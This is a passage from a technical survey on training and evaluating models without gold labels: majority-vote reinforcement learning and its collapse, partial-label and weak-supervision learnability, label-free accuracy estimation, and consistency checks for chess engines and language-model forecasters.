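Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, traced the collapse to wrong majority answers. In three Qwen3 models, the accuracy of the majority answers declined steadily before performance dropped sharply. Performance remained stable when the researchers left out every problem with a wrong majority answer, but they needed gold answers to identify those problems. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training at peak performance, which they find using a small validation set that also requires gold answers.

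Instead of counting votes, some methods reward the model's confidence, measured by low entropy or by *self-certainty*, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. These rewards have the same trivial solution as entropy regularization. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports scores for self-certainty and majority voting that are within five points of each other.

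### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues explain the early gains by looking at a whole batch of problems. Each problem contributes a *gradient*, the direction in which it would change the model's weights, and training changes the weights in the direction of the sum. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong majority answer therefore has little effect on its own problem and matters mainly if many wrong answers push the weights in the same direction.

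The researchers measured this in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients of two problems had an average cosine of 0.022, which is small but adds up over a batch. The errors introduced by wrong votes had an average cosine of about 0.0002.

For $B$ gradients of length 1 with average cosine $\rho$, the sum has length

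$$\sqrt{B\,(1 + (B-1)\rho)}$$

With 256 problems, the gold gradients add up to a length of about 41. If 100 of the problems have wrong majority answers and the errors also have length 1, the errors mostly cancel and add up to a length of only about 10, so the batch still moves the model in nearly the right direction.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by splitting the problems into two halves. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold updates from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.606. The vote update from one half and the gold update from the other had a cosine similarity of 0.600, so vote and gold updates were almost as similar as two gold updates. Among 76 problems with a wrong majority answer, the vote update still raised the expected accuracy on 82%.

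Random errors can be frequent without doing much harm. If each gold reward is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times the gold update. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it is 40% as long but points the same way. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, flipping up to 30% of the rewards at random preserved the update's direction, but flipping the same share for the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses ruined it. Rewards for confident answers also matched the gold direction less well than votes did, because confidence rewards favor the same kind of response on every problem.

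These comparisons leave out problems on which every response was wrong, because gold answers give no gradient there. Votes still give a gradient on those problems, but it can only reinforce a wrong answer. The researchers found the match at every checkpoint they examined, but training on gold answers still led to more accurate majority answers on held-out problems. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when errors are shared, for example because of a common misconception. A model that answers 0 to every problem is an extreme case.

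### How problems pull each other toward one answer

Ding offers an explanation for why more problems make collapse more likely. In his mathematical model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds $z_i$ of answer A depend on one parameter that belongs to the problem and another that all problems share. In a language model, the shared parameter could be a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. On average, training changes the log-odds at the rate

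$$\dot{z}_i = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the influence of the shared parameter, $F$ is the voting effect from before, and $\langle F \rangle$ is its average over all problems. The first term moves each problem toward its own majority answer and shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term does not shrink, because every problem contributes to the shared parameter.

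If half the problems favor A and half favor B equally strongly, the average is zero. But if the problems favor A slightly more by chance, the shared parameter makes A more likely on every problem. This increases the imbalance further while the problems' probabilities lie between 21% and 79%, and reduces it outside that range. The outcome depends on whether each problem's answer becomes fixed before the shared preference overrides it, which takes longer when there are more problems.

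In Ding's simulations, collapse began at about

$$N = \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(0.096 / F)}$$

where $F$ is the voting effect at the start and 0.096 is its maximum. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an invented value, the limit is about 370 problems if the favored answers start at 60% and about 1,900 if they start at 70%. Above 79%, the simulated problems never collapsed. This fits the finding that less certain models do worse, but nobody has measured $\lambda$ in a large language model, so the formula does not predict the observed limits of 128 and 512.

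The evidence beyond simulations comes from one small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. However, forecasts made from the untrained network were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. When rewarded for a balanced mix of answers across the batch, the network collapsed along another shared direction, and its accuracy still suffered.

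### When an early lead becomes fixed

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, study which answer a model settles on for a single question. They trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they trained for 300 steps, the answer did not later change for any of the 1,792 decided questions.

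The decisive period comes much earlier, when two answers are close and a few lucky votes can put either ahead. If each answer's log-odds change independently, the runner-up wins with a probability of about

$$P\!\left(Y > \frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $Y$ is a standard normal variable, $g$ is the leader's initial advantage in log-odds, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes and $\eta$ is the step size. In one example, the runner-up won 30% of the time. A step size one quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%, since the noise of more votes averages out before the lead becomes fixed. Smaller steps thus favor the initial leader, which helps only if the leader is right.

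In a real network, the answers also affect each other through shared weights. When unpopular answers lose probability, the leading answer more closely linked to them can lose probability too. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training and used them to forecast which answers would win. Their forecasts beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. But every answer was a single token, so the tests did not cover problems that need long reasoning. At most 64 questions shared the weights, and the model saw them repeatedly. A question's own wrong votes can accumulate under these conditions, whereas they were mostly outweighed in the large batches Wilson and colleagues used.

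### Labels for a few selected problems

A developer could buy gold labels for the problems where wrong votes do the most harm. Wang and colleagues measure the harm as the distance between the advantages computed from the vote and those computed from the gold answer. In the example with eight responses, the distance is 5.3 if the right answer is 15, which two responses gave, and 2.8 if no response was right. A label is most valuable when the model sometimes finds the right answer but the vote rejects it.

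Computing this distance requires the gold answer, so the researchers trained two small classifiers to predict the distance from the model's activations, response lengths and votes. The classifiers learn from the labels collected so far. One identifies problems whose votes are probably right, and these keep their pseudo-labels. The other chooses which of the remaining problems to have labeled, and those it doesn't choose are left out of training.

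The table shows average accuracy on six math tests after training on DAPO. For the two middle columns, 20% of the training samples had gold labels.

| Model | Before training | Votes only | Random 20% labeled | Selected 20% labeled | All labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

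Adding labels at random hardly helped, because the remaining wrong votes still caused collapse. Training on the randomly labeled problems alone worked better than also training on votes for the others. Even with labels chosen by the true distance, the 8B model reached only 39.5% when all other problems kept their votes. Much of the method's advantage therefore seems to come from discarding unreliable votes.

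### Bonuses for rare answers

A sufficiency term can reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong a bonus for rare answers has to be. Suppose the bonus is $c$ times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group. If $G - 1$ of $G$ responses agree, the majority earns a vote reward of 1, while the odd one out earns a bonus that is larger by

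$$c \ln G - c \ln \frac{G}{G-1} = c \ln (G-1)$$

If the program adds the bonus before dividing by the standard deviation, the rare answer gains the advantage when $c$ exceeds $1/\ln(G-1)$, which is about 0.37 for 16 responses and 0.24 for 64. The division enlarges the vote reward, so a bonus added afterwards must be two to three times as large.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse. Compared with using votes alone, more problems had at least one correct answer among 32 responses, but single responses were less accurate. Hwang and Hwang prove, for a simplified model of training, that a bonus treating all answers alike never changes their order. Such a bonus therefore can't overturn a wrong majority, though it can keep the correct answer available for another method to select.

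### Votes from other models

Different models may make different mistakes, so their votes could correct errors that one model repeats. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared choosing answers by the model's own votes, by votes from three other models, and by gold labels. The training method was simpler than reinforcement learning. The model answered each of 6,000 grade-school problems from GSM8K eight times, then trained on up to two responses per problem that matched the chosen answer. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

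| Model | Source of answers | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Its own votes | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| | Other models' votes | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| | Gold labels | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its own votes | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| | Other models' votes | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| | Gold labels | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

On MATH-500, training the 1.5B model on votes from other models gave most of the gain that training on gold labels did. At 7B, the model's own votes did slightly better than other models' votes on MATH-500 and GPQA. Liu suggests that a stronger model's own votes are already reliable. Another possible reason is that two of the three other models had 7 billion parameters, so the 1.5B model was learning from stronger models. Liu ran each experiment only once, and gold labels did poorly on GSM8K at 7B, so differences of a few points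 may be noise.

Other methods check the votes differently. *Co-rewarding* takes votes across original and rephrased versions of each question. In three Qwen models trained on MATH, the accuracy of these votes remained stable, while that of ordinary majority votes fell sharply. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool before they count, so that a popular wrong answer does not keep gaining votes.

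Separately trained models still share some errors. Liu also gave 198 GPQA questions to four large models from different developers. On six questions, all four models gave the same answer and the grading program marked it wrong. Two of these answers were correct but in an unexpected format. The other four were real errors with a common cause. On one chemistry question, for example, all four models gave the energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, but the reference answer was per gram. Another model trained with a reward based on their agreement would have learned the same mistake.

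## When indirect information identifies the right model

According to the theory of learning from indirect information, training can reject a wrong model only if its errors sometimes contradict the available information. A vote among four language models, for example, can't expose a mistake that all four make. Chang treats constraints, partial labels and users' responses alike as signals that narrow down the possible outputs without specifying the right one. Candidate sets are the easiest case for calculating how much narrowing is enough to identify the right model.

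### Candidate sets and the ambiguity degree

In *Learning from Partial Labels*, Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011) wanted to name the faces in the television series *Lost*. A screenplay lists the characters in each scene but doesn't show whose face is whose, so every face has a candidate set of several names. A classifier that predicts a name outside the set is certainly wrong, but nothing in the data contradicts a wrong name inside it.

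The *ambiguity degree* $\gamma$ is the highest probability that a particular wrong label appears beside the right one. For an input $x$ with right label $y$ and candidate set $s$,

$$\gamma = \max_{x,\; y,\; \ell \ne y} P(\ell \in s \mid x, y)$$

Suppose Kate is in 60% of Jack's scenes, and no character appears in a larger share of another's scenes. Then $\gamma$ is 0.6, and when a classifier mistakes Jack for Kate, the screenplay doesn't place Kate in the scene 40% of the time. In general, a wrong prediction falls outside the candidate set with probability at least $1 - \gamma$. Cour and colleagues conclude that the error rate is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the share of predictions outside their candidate sets. If $\gamma$ is 0.6 and 2% of the predicted names are outside their sets, at most 5% of the names are wrong.

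Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, use the same property to bound the number of training examples. Their theorem covers infinite families of classifiers, but the argument is simplest for $N$ classifiers, one of which is always right. Take any classifier with an error rate above $\varepsilon$. A random example exposes it with a probability of at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, so the probability that it survives $n$ independent examples is at most

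$$\big(1 - (1-\gamma)\varepsilon\big)^n \le e^{-(1-\gamma)\varepsilon n}$$

There are fewer than $N$ such classifiers, so the probability that any of them survives is at most $N$ times this. It is no more than $\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}$$

The table gives the result for 1,000 classifiers, an error rate of 10% and a 5% chance of failure.

| Information about each example | $\gamma$ | Examples that suffice |
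|---|---|---|
| The right label | 0 | 100 |
| A set that includes a given wrong label half the time | 0.5 | 199 |
| One class out of ten that it does not belong to | 0.89 | 892 |
| A set that always includes a certain wrong label | 1 | No guarantee |

The third row describes complementary labels, assuming annotators pick the excluded class at random. Eight of the nine wrong labels remain in the set, so each complementary label is worth about a ninth of a gold label.

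For the last row, Cour and colleagues give an example with three labels, in which every candidate set contains label 1 and one other label. The data fit equally well whether label 1 is right for every example or for none. A classifier that always predicts label 1 never contradicts a candidate set, so more data can't show whether it is right.

As stated, the bound becomes useless if even one rare input has a hopelessly ambiguous set, because that input raises $\gamma$ to 1. Cour and colleagues therefore prove a second version that sets such inputs aside. If these inputs make up 3% of the data, the bound on the error rises by three percentage points. In *Lost*, most characters appear with a varying mix of other characters. Over 16 episodes, the program misnamed 6% of faces when distinguishing 8 characters and 13% when distinguishing 32.

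These guarantees assume that training can minimize the number of predictions outside the sets. In practice, training minimizes a smooth loss. Cour and colleagues propose a loss that is low when the candidates have a high average score and all other labels have low scores. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible classifier, minimizing this loss finds the right labels if every input has a single right label and $\gamma$ is below 1. If the label is partly random, the classifier can predict the wrong one. In an example with four labels, label 1 is in 73 of every 125 candidate sets and label 2 is in 72, but minimizing the loss gives label 2 the highest score.

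### Mistakes the classifier can't make

An ambiguity degree of 1 does not always prevent learning. Liu and Dietterich describe a problem in which a certain wrong label always accompanies the right one, but none of the available classifiers ever confuses the two. They therefore propose a more general measure, the lowest ratio of visible errors to all errors among classifiers that make any:

$$\eta = \min_{h \text{ with errors}} \frac{P(h(x) \notin s)}{P(h(x) \ne y)}$$

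Learning succeeds with enough data if $\eta$ is above zero and the family of classifiers is not too complex. It can fail if some classifier's errors all stay inside the candidate sets, because a program that only minimizes visible errors may select it. So whether the information is sufficient depends on the classifiers as well as the labels. Stewart and Ermon, for example, redesigned their character detectors to exclude a false solution that the loss permitted.

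Liu and Dietterich also analyze groups that share one set of labels, such as a photo tagged with the objects in it but not their positions. To make the right classifier identifiable, every class must sometimes occur without each of the other classes. If every photo of a car also shows a road, a classifier that labels all cars as roads never predicts a label outside a photo's set. In distant supervision, the relation for administrative divisions nearly violated this condition, since it rarely occurred without "contains".

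This condition concerns only the label sets, so a developer can check it by counting. But the proof also assumes that an object's appearance depends only on its class, not on what else is in the photo. The guarantee is also weak. If the rarest such combination occurs in 5% of photos and each photo has five objects, the theorem guarantees only that at least 1% of errors are visible.

The learner in this analysis checks only that each prediction lies inside the set. A program could also require every tag to match at least one object, as in distant supervision. This requirement would expose the classifier that finds no cars. But if cars and roads always occurred together, a classifier that swapped the two classes would still satisfy every set of tags.

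### Signals that only hint at the label

A candidate set always contains the right label, but much indirect information is less reliable. *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) covers any signal whose probabilities depend on the label, such as a noisy annotation or a user's click. It also covers cases where the developer doesn't know exactly how the signal depends on the label.

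Let $D_y(x)$ be the set of all distributions of the signal that the developer considers possible when the right label of $x$ is $y$. The condition for learning, called *separation*, is that the sets for different labels stay a minimum distance apart:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \ge c > 0 \quad \text{for all } p \in D_y(x),\; q \in D_{y'}(x),\; y \ne y'$$

If separation holds and the possible classifiers and signal distributions are not too complex, training finds the right classifier by maximizing the probability of the observed signals. Without separation, different labels can produce signals that are arbitrarily hard to distinguish.

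A signal can identify the right model even if it has fewer values than there are labels. Suppose there are three kinds of email, and a user opens 10% of the first kind, 50% of the second and 90% of the third. We can tell little about a single email's kind from whether it was opened. But if an email's content determines its kind, a classifier must apply one rule to thousands of emails, and the correct rule makes the record of opened emails most probable. Assigning an email of the first kind to the second lowers the expected log-likelihood by 0.37.

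The example violates separation if the developer knows the three rates but not which kind has which rate. Each kind could then produce any of the three distributions, and a model that swapped the kinds would fit the record equally well.

Noisy labels can identify the right classifier if the right label is more common than each wrong label by some fixed margin. In a ten-class problem, 80% of the labels may be wrong if the errors spread evenly, because the right class still gets 20% and each wrong class only about 9%. Training can even treat such labels as if they were correct. But if annotators give one class the name of another more than half the time, the classifier will learn their mistake. Similarly, a candidate set may sometimes omit the right label, as long as it includes that label more often than any particular wrong one.

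Wang and colleagues also consider a developer who combines two signals. Suppose two annotators label emails as spam or legitimate, and their error rates are unknown. An annotator who is wrong 20% of the time on the true classes is wrong 80% of the time if the classes are swapped, so the developer can't tell from either annotator's labels alone which class is spam. But if the developer knows that the first annotator is better by a certain margin, the two sets of labels together are enough to tell. With error rates of 20% and 30%, swapping the classes would change them to 80% and 70% and make the first annotator the worse one, which contradicts what the developer knows.

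Without knowledge that links the signals, combining them can't distinguish two labels that neither signal distinguishes alone, and it can even destroy information. If one annotator is right 80% of the time and another is known to be right only 20% of the time, both are useful, since the developer can reverse the second one's labels. But if the developer mixes equal numbers of their labels without recording who gave which, the mixed labels are right half the time and therefore useless.

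These conditions must hold for every input because the theory guarantees success for every possible dataset. A particular dataset may therefore be learnable even if they don't hold. The guarantee also assumes that the right classifier is among the classifiers the learner can choose from.

### Labels seen only through a sum

Sometimes the information concerns several outputs at once, as in the pairs of emails. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) studies classifiers that have to learn individual labels from a function of several labels. In a standard test, a program is given pairs of images of handwritten digits, each pair labeled only with the sum of its two digits. A sum of 2 could come from 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2.

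Suppose every image shows the digit $a$, but the classifier calls it $b$. The data expose this mistake only if $b + b$ differs from $a + a$. Wang and colleagues prove that this simple test is both necessary and sufficient when one classifier labels all the inputs and the examples are independent draws. For a known function $\sigma$ of $M$ labels, the condition is

$$\sigma(a, a, \dots, a) \ne \sigma(b, b, \dots, b) \quad \text{for all } a \ne b$$

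Sums and products satisfy this condition. A function that indicates only whether two labels differ does not, because two spam emails give the same result as two legitimate ones. This is why marking pairs as "same class" or "different class" could not, in general, distinguish the spam filter from its opposite.

To see why the test is sufficient for pairs, let $e_{ab}$ be the probability that a random image shows $a$ and the classifier calls it $b$. The classifier makes this same mistake on both images in a pair with probability $e_{ab}^2$, and the condition guarantees that the result is then wrong. Ten digits allow 90 kinds of mistake. If their probabilities add up to an error rate of 10%, the squares of those probabilities add up to at least $0.1^2/90$, or about 0.00011. So at least one pair in 9,000, on average, exposes an error.

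That is very slow, but learning from sums is much faster. A classifier with a 10% error rate makes exactly one mistake on 18% of pairs, and a single mistake always changes the sum. With products, a mistake on one digit changes nothing if the other digit is 0, so the guarantee is weaker, though both functions eventually allow learning.

Using separate classifiers makes errors harder to detect. If the first image always shows a 1 and the second always shows a 7, two classifiers can label them 7 and 1 without changing the sum. The theorem for this case therefore also requires that none of the available classifiers is wrong almost all the time, which a small labeled dataset can ensure. Another example uses one classifier for digits and another for the signs + and ×. Data that contain only the digit 2 can't distinguish the signs, because $2 + 2 = 2 \times 2$. Restricting the digits to 3 through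 9 removes the problem.

The self-driving car that confuses pedestrians with red lights fails the same test, because it must stop for a pedestrian whatever the color of the light.

Wang and colleagues also tested the harder problem of learning digits from a weighted sum whose weights were unknown whole numbers from 1 to 5. With 4,000 pairs of unlabeled digits, four of the methods recognized 96% to 98% of digits. Supervised training reached 93% with 4,000 labeled digits and 96% with 8,000. With sums of four digits and 10,000 examples, however, the best method reached only 51%, or 78% if it started from a classifier trained on 16 labeled digits. When the weights were known, accuracy stayed above 98% even for sums of ten digits, so most of the difficulty came from having to learn the weights as well as the digits.

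### Constraints that say the same about every input

<br>

A law of physics or a rule of logic is the same for every example, unlike a candidate set or a sum, so the information has to come from how the constraint interacts with the unlabeled inputs. Maria-Florina Balcan and Avrim Blum developed a general framework for this case. The developer defines when a classifier is *compatible* with an input, for example when its outputs on an email pair add up to 1. The developer then uses unlabeled data to rule out classifiers that are often incompatible, and labels to choose among the rest.

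The calculation for candidate sets carries over. A classifier that violates the constraint on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs survives $n$ unlabeled examples with a probability of at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. With 1,000 classifiers, 106 unlabeled examples are enough to eliminate every classifier that violates the constraint on more than 10% of inputs, with a 2.5% chance of failure. If $K$ classifiers can remain, the number of labels needed to find one with an error rate of at most 10%, again with a 2.5% chance of failure, is

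$$\frac{\ln(K/0.025)}{0.1}$$

This is 60 labels if ten classifiers remain, compared with 100 without a constraint, for the same 5% total chance of failure.

The number of remaining classifiers is only a rough guide to how many labels are needed, because the answer also depends on how much the classifiers differ. If only the right spam filter and its opposite remain, one label is enough to identify the right one, since the two disagree about every email, but the formula gives 44.

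In this framework, a constraint is useless if every classifier satisfies it, because unlabeled data then eliminate nothing. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues about contrast-consistent search comes close to this case. A false constraint is worse, since it can eliminate the right classifier. Trivial solutions are easy to remove once there are some labels. For example, a constant classifier may satisfy the constraint perfectly, but two labeled examples from different classes rule it out.

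A neural network can represent too many functions to count in this way. The coherence theorem of Qiu and colleagues (2026) replaces the count with a prior probability for each complete set of answers. Its bound contains $-\log_2 P(\pi)$, which equals $\log_2 K$ if the prior is uniform over $K$ sets of answers. The prior gives incoherent sets of answers a lower probability rather than eliminating them, so more labels are needed to justify them.

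### Working out accuracy from agreement

Labels are also unnecessary for measuring accuracy if several sources make independent errors. Suppose three sources classify emails as spam (+1) or legitimate (−1), both classes are equally common, and each source is equally accurate on both. A source with accuracy $a$ has a correlation of $c = 2a - 1$ with the truth. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two sources is the product of their correlations with the truth:

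$$r_{12} = c_1 c_2, \qquad r_{13} = c_1 c_3, \qquad r_{23} = c_2 c_3$$

With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the values of $c$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the pairwise correlations are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A developer who sees only the correlations can reverse the calculation:

$$c_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

So $c_1$ is 0.8 or −0.8, and the other two values follow from it. The accuracies are either 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These solutions differ only in that every source's output is flipped, so knowing that any one source is better than chance is enough to choose between them. Two sources would not be enough, because a single correlation of 0.48 could come from $c$ values of 0.8 and 0.6 or of 0.96 and 0.5.

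Dawid and Skene used this kind of reasoning in 1979 to estimate the error rates of doctors who assessed the same patients. They treated the true answers as latent variables and fitted the model with EM. Ratner and colleagues introduced *data programming* in 2016. Its sources are short programs, written by a developer, that each label some examples and abstain on others. The method estimates how accurate the programs are, combines their outputs into a probability for each label, and trains a classifier on these probabilities.

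The estimated accuracies determine how much weight each source gets. If the 90%-accurate source classifies an email as spam and the other two disagree, the odds of spam are $9 \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{3}{7}$, or about 0.96 to 1. The email's pseudo-label is then 49% spam, whereas a majority vote would have treated the email as certainly legitimate.

### Sources that share errors

If errors are not independent, the same equations can give badly wrong answers. Suppose the first two sources are identical copies, each 60% accurate, and the third is independent and 90% accurate. The copies have a correlation of 1 with each other and of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ with the third source. The formula then gives

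$$c_1^2 = \frac{1 \times 0.16}{0.16} = 1, \qquad c_3^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{1} = 0.0256$$

The estimated accuracy is 100% for the copies and 58% for the best source. In test-time reinforcement learning, the responses counted in the vote all come from one model, so they are more like copies than independent sources.

With more sources, the developer can detect such a problem but not always locate it. If four sources are independent, $r_{12} r_{34}$ must equal $r_{13} r_{24}$. If the developer adds another independent source with 90% accuracy to the example, the first product is 0.64 and the second is 0.0256, so some errors must be shared. But two explanations fit equally well, however much unlabeled data the developer collects. Either the first two sources are copies with 60% accuracy, or they are perfect and the other two are 58% accurate with many errors in common.

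Platanios, Blum and Mitchell showed in 2014 that accuracies can still be estimated under weaker assumptions than independence. One natural assumption is that errors depend on each other as little as the data allow. Here that assumption would favor the wrong explanation, which requires shared errors to be only 15 percentage points more common than independence would predict. The two copies are actually wrong together on 40% of emails, which is 24 points more than independence would predict.

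The developer therefore needs outside knowledge of which sources share errors. When the sources are programs, their code can show this. *Inferring Generative Model Structure with Static Analysis*, by Varma, He and colleagues, describes Coral, a system that looks for heuristics with common inputs. In one example, three heuristics judge whether a bone tumor is aggressive from its area, its perimeter, and the ratio of its intensity to its perimeter. The last two both use the perimeter, so an error in the perimeter could make both wrong. Coral finds this link without any data and includes it in the model that estimates the heuristics' accuracies.

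Varma and colleagues prove that the number of unlabeled examples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of heuristics and modeled dependencies. They make the same three assumptions as Ratner and colleagues: the model can represent the true distribution, labeled data would be enough to estimate it, and the heuristics together give a reasonably good estimate of each label. The first assumption fails if the model omits an important dependency.

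Coral improved F1 scores by up to 3.81 points over a method that infers dependencies statistically from the heuristics' outputs. On a radiology task, adding images that only the heuristics had labeled raised accuracy by 3.07 points over supervised training alone. But the heuristics' code doesn't reveal every dependency. A tumor's area and perimeter are separate inputs, but both tend to be larger in larger tumors, so Coral needs data to detect that link. In Varma and colleagues' experiments, modeling such links between inputs rarely helped much.

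## Constraining the outputs of models that exceed human ability

In most of the cases so far, researchers could use gold labels to check whether a constraint had produced the right model. If a model knows more than people do, nobody can supply those labels. But people who can't judge an answer may still know rules that correct answers must satisfy. Someone with no idea whether Argentina will win a football World Cup still knows that its chance of winning can't be higher than its chance of getting through the group stage.

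Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose testing models with such rules. A rule has the form

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

In the football example, $P$ holds if the first event can't happen without the second, and $Q$ holds if the first probability is no higher than the second. A violation proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong but doesn't show which.

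### Detecting errors or training on the rule

A developer can use a rule to find errors in a finished model or to constrain a model during training. Consistent answers may still be wrong, so passing a check is stronger evidence that an answer is right when fewer wrong answers pass. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and all of its right answers and 40% of its wrong answers pass. The probability that a passing answer is right is then $0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) \approx 71\%$.

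Suppose the developer then trains the model until every answer passes the check. The model is now always right if training corrected the wrong answers, but right only half the time if training just made them consistent. The check gives the same result in both cases, so it can no longer help distinguish a good model from a bad one. The language models that learned to agree with themselves by answering 0 to every problem are an extreme example. Rules that the developer keeps out of training can still reveal errors, unless training has taught the model to satisfy those as well.

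### Chess engines that misjudge a rotated board

Chess programs play far better than people, who can see which program wins a game but often can't judge a single move. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. It should also stay about the same after a player makes the only legal move, or the move Leela recommends.

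| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changes by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare but could decide a game. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put the chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

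Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Random sampling also missed many of the worst errors. When the researchers used a genetic algorithm to look for positions with large inconsistencies, rating changes above 0.5 were 4 to 10 times as common as in a random sample. None of these tests can detect an error that Leela makes consistently.

### Inconsistent forecasts and bail decisions

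Forecasts are hard to evaluate for a different reason, which is that nobody knows the answers yet. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 about future events and checked four rules. One of them, Bayes' rule, holds because there are two ways to calculate the probability that events A and B both happen:

$$P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to A, 0.4 to B, 0.6 to A given B, and 0.3 to B given A, the two sides of Bayes' rule, P(A | B)P(B) and P(B | A)P(A), are 0.24 and 0.15. The paper measures the violation by the square root of their difference, here 0.3, and counts any violation above 0.2 as strong. The table shows how often the models' forecasts strongly violated each rule.

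| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rephrasing a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities only rise or only fall, such as sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent except on Bayes' rule. That exception is partly due to how the paper measures violations. It takes the square root of the difference between the two sides of Bayes' rule, so a difference of 0.04 already counts as a strong violation, whereas the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to a total that differs from 1 by 0.2.

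The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants, then made each defendant's criminal record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. This rate is fairly low, perhaps because the descriptions contained only a few facts and the model could apply a simple rule. A simple rule can be consistent and still unjust, since a model that denied everyone bail would also pass this test.

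A model that predicts human rights violations from court cases was less stable. Rephrasing a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rephrasing the fact it weighted most reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

### Betting against a forecaster

Comparing or adding up violations of the negation rule and Bayes' rule requires a common unit. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure violations in money. They treat the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculate the profit a trader could guarantee whatever the outcome, which economists call *arbitrage*.

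In this market, a trader who moves an event's probability from $a$ to $p$ earns $\log(p/a)$ if it happens and $\log\frac{1-p}{1-a}$ if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives an event probability $a$ and its negation probability $b$, and the trader moves them to $p$ and $1 - p$. The total profit is

$$2\log p - \log\big(a(1-b)\big) \quad \text{or} \quad 2\log(1-p) - \log\big((1-a)b\big)$$

depending on whether the event happens. Raising $p$ increases one profit and reduces the other, so the guaranteed profit is highest where they are equal. There it is

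$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

The trader's guaranteed profit is zero when $a + b = 1$. If a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, the trader moves these to about 45% and 55% and is sure to earn 0.01. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they allow a profit of 0.057, so the same gap counts as a more serious mistake near certainty.

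Paleka and colleagues applied ten rules to models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They counted a profit of at least 0.01 as a violation. By this standard, o1-mini violated the negation rule on more than half of the pairs.

They then compared the profits with accuracy on questions whose outcomes had since become known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, so a positive correlation means more consistent models were also more accurate. The last row gives the correlation for the models' error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge.

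| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
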